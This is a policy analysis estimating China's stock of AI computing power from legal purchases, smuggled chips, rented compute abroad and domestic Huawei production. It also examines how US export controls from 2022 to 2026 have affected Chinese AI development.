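Legal purchases are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. Zakaria uses Epoch AI's sales data to estimate the total at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. About half comes from nearly 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold until April 2025. Most of the rest comes from A100s that Chinese companies bought before October 2022, and from the A800s and H800s that Nvidia later designed for them. The total leaves out the H200, because Nvidia has shipped few of them to China.

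### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of smuggling, puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one for each end of the smuggling route.

On the export side, Epoch AI listed every public allegation that chips had gone missing or left the legal supply chain. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine tenths of them. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, and journalists found that Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could locate in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations are unproven and some chips may never have reached China. It then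 assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light and scaled the result up to 530,000 H100-equivalents.

At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers that reporters had found by the likely sales of each. This gave 700,000.

The weakest part of the smuggling estimates is the assumed share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumed a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The same list of cases implies eight times as many smuggled chips at 10 percent as at 80 percent. Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 has a similar weakness, since the Supermicro indictment raised his median for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000.

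Later evidence points toward the upper half of Epoch AI's range. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and Malaysia is only one route. In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If they were all H100s, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly 1.1 million chips. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the figure in H100-equivalents would be higher. But it also covers most of a year beyond the period in Epoch AI's range.

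Reporters have traced some of the chips to particular buildings. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents for 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang. Their owner, a drone distributor, had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The rent was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350 percent above the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies a business relationship with the owner. If the documents are genuine, the price suggests that smuggled chips are available but scarce, since a company that could easily get them elsewhere would not pay so much.

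### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

The largest and least certain item in Zakaria's estimate is the computing power that Chinese companies can use in foreign data centres. He puts it at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of this is in Southeast Asia, where the biggest unknown is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Zakaria assigned a range to each known project and added a multiplier for those that nobody has found. He also asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

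The amount of compute available to rent puts a rough limit on how much China could be renting. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that companies could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Zakaria's central figure would be 11 percent of those 9 million, and his highest would be a fifth. Both are possible, because China has many AI companies and few other ways to get the newest chips.

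Some Chinese companies also bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. For about a year from May 2025, American rules were unclear about whether these subsidiaries needed a licence. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source's estimate that companies with Chinese links may have obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips outside China in that time. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so even 200,000 of them would equal about 500,000 H100s. Adding these chips to Zakaria's figure would count many of them twice, because the subsidiaries' data centres are among those that Chinese developers use remotely.

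Megaspeed's missing chips are similarly hard to classify. The company rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). If the 50,000 missing chips turn out to be serving Chinese customers from an uncatalogued data centre in Southeast Asia, they count as overseas compute rather than smuggling. If they serve other customers, they belong in neither category.

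The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a newer estimate in October 2026. It expected Chinese companies to have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later if earlier trends continued, according to the Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). Those trends probably won't continue. After the US government announced its rule on rented compute in November, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, The Information reported in *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

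### Kimi K3 and the servers in Thailand

The best-known claim about overseas chips concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, part of Nvidia's Blackwell line, and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment.

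McGuire and others have since repeated this as a claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. Kratsios was more cautious about the chips, saying "likely" and referring to Moonshot's models in general. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence for his other accusation, that Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3.

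Whether Moonshot broke the law depends on how it got access to Blackwell chips. American rules barred Chinese companies from buying the chips without a licence, but before November 2026 they generally allowed these companies to rent time on chips that stayed outside China. Kratsios called the access a breach of export rules, which fits acquiring servers better than renting them.

China rejected the American accusations and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). On 27 July the commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026). Both replies dealt mainly with distillation, so Beijing has largely not answered the claim about Thailand.

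The abandoned Indonesian deal makes it believable that Moonshot relied on overseas chips, but it does not show where the company trained Kimi K3.

### Chips that China has made

Zakaria estimates that chips from Chinese designers total about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of that, mostly through its Ascend 910C, while Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu each account for less than a tenth. Zakaria worked from company reports and Epoch AI's data, so he is more confident in the number of chips than in their speed, which few outsiders have measured.

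Many of these chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had used a shell company to obtain about $500 million worth of TSMC's wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. Chinese factories therefore could not have made all 904,000 on their own.

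### Adding it up

The table uses Epoch AI's newer figures for smuggling and Zakaria's for everything else. It covers chips through roughly the end of 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 395 | 460 | 570 |
| Smuggling | 290 | 660 | 1,600 |
| Use of chips abroad | 600 | 1,030 | 1,800 |
| Chinese chips | 560 | 900 | 1,100 |
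| Total | 1,845 | 3,050 | 5,070 |

The totals slightly overstate the uncertainty. The total would be 1.8 million only if all four items were at the bottom of their ranges, which is unlikely unless the errors share a cause. Zakaria's range also comes from adding the low ends together and the high ends together.

Two rough checks support the middle figure. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI companies need for their workloads and also arrived at 2.8 million, though he admitted to more guesswork. The second check comes from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader of Zakaria's article pointed out. The speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the total is for 16-bit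 arithmetic, or about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit. The table's middle figure for chips inside China is about 2 million, or 1.4 million without the smuggled ones.

American designers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Subtracting the chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or used remotely leaves the rest of the world, led by the United States, with about six times China's compute. The ratio is about ten to one using the low estimate of China's total and about three to one using the high estimate. The United States alone would have a somewhat smaller lead, since European, Gulf and other Asian companies own some of these chips.

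The Institute for Progress expects China to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 24 percent accessed remotely and 22 percent smuggled. In a study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million that year, more than all American designers sold in the previous four years. If both forecasts are right, the rest of the world's lead over China will grow to about nine to one, even though China's stock will grow by half. Some chips that Nvidia ships late in the year will not be running until 2027.

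### What limits Chinese production

Finer circuits fit more transistors (tiny switches) into the same area of silicon, but American and allied rules block exports to China of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip factory, uses older machines that must print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at about half TSMC's density until 2030.

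Huawei can make up for this with larger chips, but larger chips fail more often. Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with D defects per square millimetre, a chip of area A has a yield Y of

Y = e^(−D × A)

A factory that gets a 70 percent yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would get only 12 percent on an 800-square-millimetre AI chip at the same defect rate. This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C used two of about 665. At that defect rate, the change would raise the yield of each piece from 18 to 35 percent. But it also leaves less silicon in each finished chip, so the 950 does only about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 from 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR, one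 of two versions of the 950, between the H100 and the H200. But it also gives the 950PR an estimated speed of 2.8 times that of an H20, which is only about 0.4 times that of an H100.

In 2026, however, memory limited China's output of AI chips more than processors did. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that making millions of Ascend processors a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers. But most AI chips also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign stacks in late 2024, just before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining share in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to mass-produce this memory.

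Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how much that output depends on the memory supply. It lists the number of chips, with their H100-equivalents in the last column.

| Chip | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth | 120,000 |
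| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100-equivalents. Without foreign memory, Huawei could have produced about 500,000, three quarters of that from the 950PR. The 950PR's slower memory is suited to processing a prompt but not to generating the answer.

Chinese developers also have to move their programs from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Software can matter as much as hardware. On the same type of Nvidia server, one program for serving models produced almost five times as much text per chip as another. CANN should improve as more Chinese laboratories use it and report its faults, so the gap in actual performance between the two companies' chips could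 narrow even while the gap in their specifications widens.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Forecasters agree that Huawei will produce at most a few percent of Nvidia's compute through 2028. The table gives Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's, except for the Institute for Progress, which compares Huawei with all American production.

| Forecast of Huawei's output | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
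| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million chips, 4% | 4 million chips, 2% | |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million chips, under 4% | | |
| Epoch AI, only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 0.5% | About 1% | About 1% |
| Institute for Progress | 1 to 2% | | |

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, uses deliberately generous assumptions. Its figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 was double the highest public estimate at the time, but it now matches Epoch AI's best estimate of Huawei's production that year. The figure in Feith's testimony, published by Hudson Institute, is the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, that is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's 880,000.

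The institute may have assumed less foreign memory than Epoch AI did, since Huawei's output without foreign memory would be close to the institute's range. Its October forecast seems to assume a much larger supply. In that forecast, China's compute grows from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027. Remote access accounts for 1.8 million of the increase, which leaves 2.4 million for smuggling, legal purchases and Chinese production. Huawei makes most of China's chips, and Epoch AI doesn't expect it to reach a million a year with Chinese high-bandwidth memory until 2028. To supply the 2.4 million, China would need a large contribution in 2027 either from smuggling and licensed sales or from other Chinese chipmakers and chips with slower memory.

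The forecasts depend most on how quickly CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects the company to devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by 2028. Smuggling could add to the supply, but Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

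Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from about one million in 2028. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but several times China's total stock in 2025. American officials who assumed the 1 percent share would hold through 2030 would badly underestimate how much compute China could add.

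### Why a country short of chips can release strong models

Estimates of compute are much less certain than tests of models. The statistical error in CAISI's test of V4 was equivalent to less than a month of progress, and anyone with enough chips can repeat the test. By contrast, the high estimate of China's compute is nearly three times the low one, and the evidence comes largely from indictments, leaks and company accounts. The ranges also leave out several sources of error. Analysts do not know how many chips have burned out, or how many smuggled chips work in clusters large enough for training, since Nvidia does not service them.

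The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia also depends on the unit. Huawei's output from Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's measured by arithmetic speed, and about 3 percent measured by memory speed. Memory speed is a better measure for running models, which often depends more on memory, but a less suitable one for much of training.

A good model is also weak evidence of a large chip stock, because one training run takes far less compute than serving many users. Training a model on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of running it on one, since training also requires calculating how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 on 33 trillion tokens, which took about as much arithmetic as handling 100 trillion tokens for users. A service with 100 million daily users, each sending and receiving a total of 10,000 tokens a day, would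 need that much every 100 days.

The stock is also large compared with a single training run. A run using 30,000 H100-equivalents for three months would occupy about 1 percent of a stock of 3 million. But no Chinese company controls the whole stock, and the chips are scattered. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's large Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

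Overseas chips can help with these runs. Zakaria doubted that Chinese developers could use them for large-scale training because sending data that far causes delays. A reader objected that the delay should not prevent training, which seems right because the chips exchange most of their data within the same building. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

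A shortage of chips still slows development, because the final training run is only part of the work. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and the later training that teaches a model particular skills. A company with few chips can try fewer ideas between releases, and it may have to choose between serving customers and doing research. DeepSeek's difficulty serving the larger V4 was better evidence of a shortage than the model's scores.

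## What export controls have done so far

American export controls are only one cause of China's chip shortage. Chinese companies have less money for chips than their American rivals, and in 2026 Beijing kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington had approved for sale. Washington has also tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again, so any effect depends on which rules applied at the time.

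### The rules from 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced two sets of restrictions, described in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One covered sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and items for supercomputers. The other covered machines for making advanced chips, and goods that would help Chinese firms build such machines. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* adds that Americans needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

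BIS gave military reasons for the rule, mainly China's development of weapons and surveillance systems. There is no public data on whether the controls have slowed either. Analysts usually look instead at how far China's commercial models lag, which may be a poor guide to progress in its weapons laboratories.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the originals. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connections, so the two chips needed licences. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368 on the regulators' measure of computing speed, just under a new limit of 2,400.

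The 2023 rule also required licences to export chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, and to dozens of countries from which buyers might pass them on to China. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei was buying from South Korea.

The broadest rule never took full effect. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. It also created the first controls on model weights, but only for some advanced closed models. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations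 with other countries.

BIS also made a concession in trade talks. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. Six weeks later, after a truce with Beijing, it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

The performance of the best chip Nvidia could lawfully sell to China has therefore risen and fallen. The table compares each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's.

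| Period | Best Nvidia chip on lawful sale | Speed, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 0.3 |
| Until October 2023 | H800 | 1 |
| Until April 2025 | H20 | 0.15 |
| April to July 2025 | None | |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 0.15 |
| Since January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 1 |

In the first year of the controls, Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which was about three times as fast as the chips they had bought before. They would have preferred the H100, because the H800's slower connections between chips made large training runs harder. But the chip shortage probably began about a year after the controls were introduced in October 2022.

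### The rules of 2026

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips up to about the level of the H200, and began to review each application separately. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that sales not delay any American customer's order, that China receive at most half as much of a product as American customers have, and that an American laboratory test samples from each shipment. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that the testing brings chips from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them.

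One licence condition fits badly with Chinese developers' practice of releasing open-weight models. If a Chinese buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must confirm that nobody will, without BIS approval, share the weights of models trained on them with users not named in the licence. Read literally, this would stop an Alibaba cloud customer from training an open-weight model on licensed H200s.

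The January rule closed most of the gap in quality between the best chip under export control and the best one outside it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the rule cut the ratio between the two from 23.6 to 3.54. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, then pushed its staff to approve H200 sales faster under the new rule, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

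The Diffusion rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement for a licence to sell to Chinese-owned companies outside China. When BIS said it would not enforce the rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the requirement still applied and always had. But the guidance allowed legitimate data centres to keep using the chips they already had.

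In mid-November 2026 BIS went after rented compute, with the rule that requires licences to supply data centres serving Chinese companies on a large scale. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several connected sites, because the rule counts them together. Morrison Foerster lists several other changes:

- Suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Four of the five have featured in reports of Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips.
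- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip, which should make orders through shell companies like Huawei's harder.
- Most of the Diffusion rule finally left the books, 18 months after the administration abandoned it.

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for a regulator. The administration was divided over how to police chip sales. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

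Bills before Congress would make some of the controls harder to reverse. The administration can now allow sales of Blackwell chips to China by changing its own rules, as it did with the H200, but the AI Overwatch Act would temporarily prevent it from doing so.

### Beijing's own restrictions

Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and then the H200, but it slightly eased its position in July 2026. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

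The first H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval to import them, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). The chips may be there because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, while Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence if a Chinese company wants the chips in a third country such as Singapore.

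AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each when Nvidia stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Divided across the Hong Kong stockpile, that would come to $4,000 a chip, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the people who described the stockpile to Reuters overestimated its size.

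An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the stockpile, if its reported size is right, equals about a fifth of the compute Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. The shortage of late 2026 was therefore partly Beijing's choice.

### The missing comparison

The effect of the export controls is the difference between China today and China as it would be if its companies had been able to buy any chip since 2022. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and the usual substitutes for that comparison are poor.

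There is not enough data to compare Chinese AI before and after the controls, because Epoch AI's daily record of China's lag begins in 2023, after the first rule. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after that rule, and investors in both countries began to put far more money into language models. Any change in Chinese AI after 2022 could therefore come from the controls, the investment boom or both.

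Comparing China with other countries also reveals little about the effect of the controls. European developers can buy all the Nvidia chips they can afford, but no European company matches Alibaba or ByteDance in size and AI spending. If European models trail Chinese ones, that shows only that access to chips is not enough to compete.

This leaves analysts with indirect evidence, such as signs that Chinese developers are short of chips or that they or their suppliers have adapted to the controls.

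### Shortages and delays

Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Lin Junyang and DeepSeek, have reported a shortage of computing power. But American developers report shortages too, and a small company may be unable to pay for more.

Prices are better evidence because they reflect how much scarcer chips are in China than elsewhere. The high rent in Moonshot's disputed Qingyang documents suggests that the controls were working even though these chips had got past them. However, part of the premium may cover the owner's legal risk.

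EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported that a mainland Chinese quote for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in the year to late October. A Chinese university's purchase that month listed H200s at 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each. The rise is harder to attribute to American rules, because Washington had legalised H200 sales during that year. Growing demand, action against smugglers and Beijing's import restrictions probably all contributed.

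Beijing's decision in July also suggests that domestic chips were not good and plentiful enough to replace the H200. Chinese officials want companies to use domestic chips, so they would otherwise have had good reason to refuse the H200. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

Evidence that the shortage delayed particular models is weaker. Trouble training R2 on Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek, but the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use them, so the delay came at least partly from Beijing's policy. The clearest link between compute and timing is a forecast by Moonshot, which expects longer gaps between its major models if it loses its overseas chips.

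### Doing more with weaker chips

The best-known evidence against the controls is DeepSeek's V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s, far fewer chips than American companies were using for their largest models. The chips must constantly exchange results during training, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level code to get around the H800's slow connections.

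DeepSeek's V3 shows that good engineers can save a great deal of compute, and that the 2022 rule restricted the wrong property of chips. It doesn't show that chips no longer matter, because the 2,048 H800s it was trained on do as much arithmetic as the same number of H100s. DeepSeek bought the H800s lawfully, before BIS barred their sale to China. A model of V3's quality trained entirely on Chinese chips would have been stronger evidence that the controls do not work.

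The controls may have pushed Chinese researchers toward methods that save compute. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) examined research publications and found that China's relative emphasis on such methods, including compressing models and running them on small devices, grew after the 2022 controls. They also counted how often developers copied, or "forked", public software projects for language models to modify them. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

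The difference of 0.131 is one extra fork per project about every eight weeks. That is a modest change, though the divergence was greatest around rules that restricted compute. Jin and colleagues describe an association, and other explanations are possible. For example, Chinese developers had less money than American ones even before the controls, so they would have had reason to look for savings anyway.

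DeepSeek published its efficiency methods along with its model weights, so American developers could use them on far more chips. The controls may therefore have encouraged research that helped both countries, and the lag between Chinese and American models would not measure that shared benefit.

### Chinese chipmakers

When BIS asked for comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap that American companies left. Chinese makers held 41 percent of their home market in 2025, so the warning seems to have been right.

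Chinese companies' share of the chip market in China can rise even if they sell no more chips. Suppose Nvidia sells 900 chips there and Chinese companies sell 100. If export controls cut Nvidia's sales to 144 and Chinese companies still sell 100, their share rises from 10 to 41 percent. Chinese production did in fact grow, but how much of that growth the controls caused cannot be inferred from market share.

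After Washington eased the controls and allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing kept most of the chips out. If the controls had been the main reason for its drive for self-reliance, legal access to the chips should have weakened that drive. One explanation is that Chinese leaders wanted an independent chip industry all along, as Made in China 2025 suggests. Another is that the controls convinced them that American supply was unreliable, and that a licence Washington could cancel did not change their minds. Under either explanation, selling chips now would do little to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the argument for sales depends on slowing it.

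### Chipmaking machines

Export controls on chips take effect faster than controls on chipmaking machines. When the United States blocks a chip, Chinese developers feel the loss within months, though they keep the chips they already have. The loss grows as Nvidia's newer models improve, and it can end as soon as a government changes its policy. Chinese factories can keep using machines they bought before the rules for decades, and they may not feel the lack of the machines they could not buy until several years later, when they try to make a finer generation of chips.

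Controls that take effect slowly give Chinese factories time to stockpile equipment. BIS explained in 2023 that it had imposed the first rule quickly because six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire important machines. U.S. allies moved more slowly. Dutch controls on ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines took effect in stages from September 2023, and China accounted for 49 percent of ASML's machine sales in each of the first two quarters of 2024, according to the company's accounts. Those machines will support Chinese production for years, regardless of later U.S. policy.

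The most important restriction on chipmaking machines predates the October 2022 chip controls, so an analysis that starts with those controls would omit it. Since 2019, the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the licence ASML needs to export its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. These machines print the finest circuits.

The effect of controls on chipmaking machines is a little easier to judge, because the Taiwanese company TSMC offers a partial comparison. TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with deep ultraviolet machines like those SMIC uses. It adopted extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019, and by 2020 its newest chips were about 50 percent denser, according to industry estimates. SMIC was making 7-nanometre-class chips by 2022. Four years later, its best mass-production process is about 25 percent denser than TSMC's 2018 process. TSMC had more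 money and experience, so the machines explain only part of the difference. But density depends on lithography far more directly than the quality of a language model depends on any one chip.

The memory controls may have had the clearest effect, since Huawei still relies on foreign memory for a large part of its output. The effect could be temporary, because CXMT is expanding.

Chip controls give Huawei revenue, and controls on machines and memory limit how many chips it can make with that revenue. If Washington restricted chips but not machines, the added revenue would fund much of the industry Washington wanted to prevent.

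### Three explanations of a steady lag

A Chinese lag that stays at about seven months is consistent with at least three explanations, though supporters of the controls sometimes cite the lag as proof that they work, and opponents cite the strength of Chinese models as proof that they do not.

1. The controls add a fixed delay. Chinese developers can do whatever American ones do, but they wait longer for chips, so each model comes out, say, four months later than it otherwise would.
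2. The controls do nothing. Seven months is how long it takes to study or distil the leader's models, train a comparable one and release it.
3. The controls offset a faster Chinese pace. Without them Chinese developers would make 14.4 months of American progress every 12 months, and the shortage of chips slows them to the American pace.

Under the first two explanations, AI improves at the same speed in both countries with or without controls. The table shows how many months China would lag if Washington lifted the controls and Chinese developers could use the new chips immediately.

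| Explanation | With controls | 1 year after lifting | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No effect | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Offset | 7 | 4.6 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

China's steady lag in AI could mean that export controls do nothing or that they offset a faster Chinese pace. If they do nothing, Washington could lift them without losing any of its lead. If they offset a faster pace, lifting them would put China slightly ahead within three years. The lag alone could justify either keeping the controls or lifting them.

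Washington has just tightened the controls, and the effect on Chinese releases may show how much compute matters. Data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If compute doesn't matter, Chinese releases should continue on schedule. If a shortage causes a fixed delay, China's lag behind American models should rise once and then settle. If the controls were offsetting a faster Chinese pace, the lag should keep growing. One year will probably not be enough to distinguish a single rise from continued growth, because the lag moved between 4 and 14 months in the years before the rule.

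Moonshot's forecast is easier to check. If the company is four months behind whenever it releases a model, its lag just before the next release is ten months with a six-month release cycle and sixteen months with a twelve-month cycle.

American companies are also improving their safeguards against distillation, so slower Chinese progress in 2027 would not by itself prove that the new rule was the cause. Comparing Chinese companies could separate the two causes, because they all face the same safeguards but some have rented far more compute abroad. If only the heavy renters fall behind, the rule is the likely cause, and if all the companies do, the safeguards are a better explanation.

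Beijing could still spoil the test by letting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland early in 2027. They would replace more than half of the compute that Chinese companies were probably using abroad at the end of 2025, so Chinese models might appear on time even though the rule had cut off a large part of their developers' supply.

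## Whether limits on computing power can be checked

Export controls and a shared limit on AI development both require knowing where the chips are, who uses them and how much computation they do. Owners may have reasons to hide all three. Compute is still easier to check than most other parts of AI, such as datasets and algorithms, because a large training run needs thousands of physical chips, a lot of electricity and a supply chain with only a few companies at its top.

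What counts as a violation depends on the rule. Under the American chip controls, it could be having a Blackwell chip in Shenzhen without a licence. Under the November rule on rented compute, it could be knowingly shipping chips without a licence to a Malaysian data centre that serves a Chinese company on a large scale. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a ceiling for training runs, a violation would be a larger run in either country, possibly on chips that the other government did not know about. BIS enforces the two American rules, largely with records that exporters supply, but nobody yet has the job of checking an agreement between the two governments.

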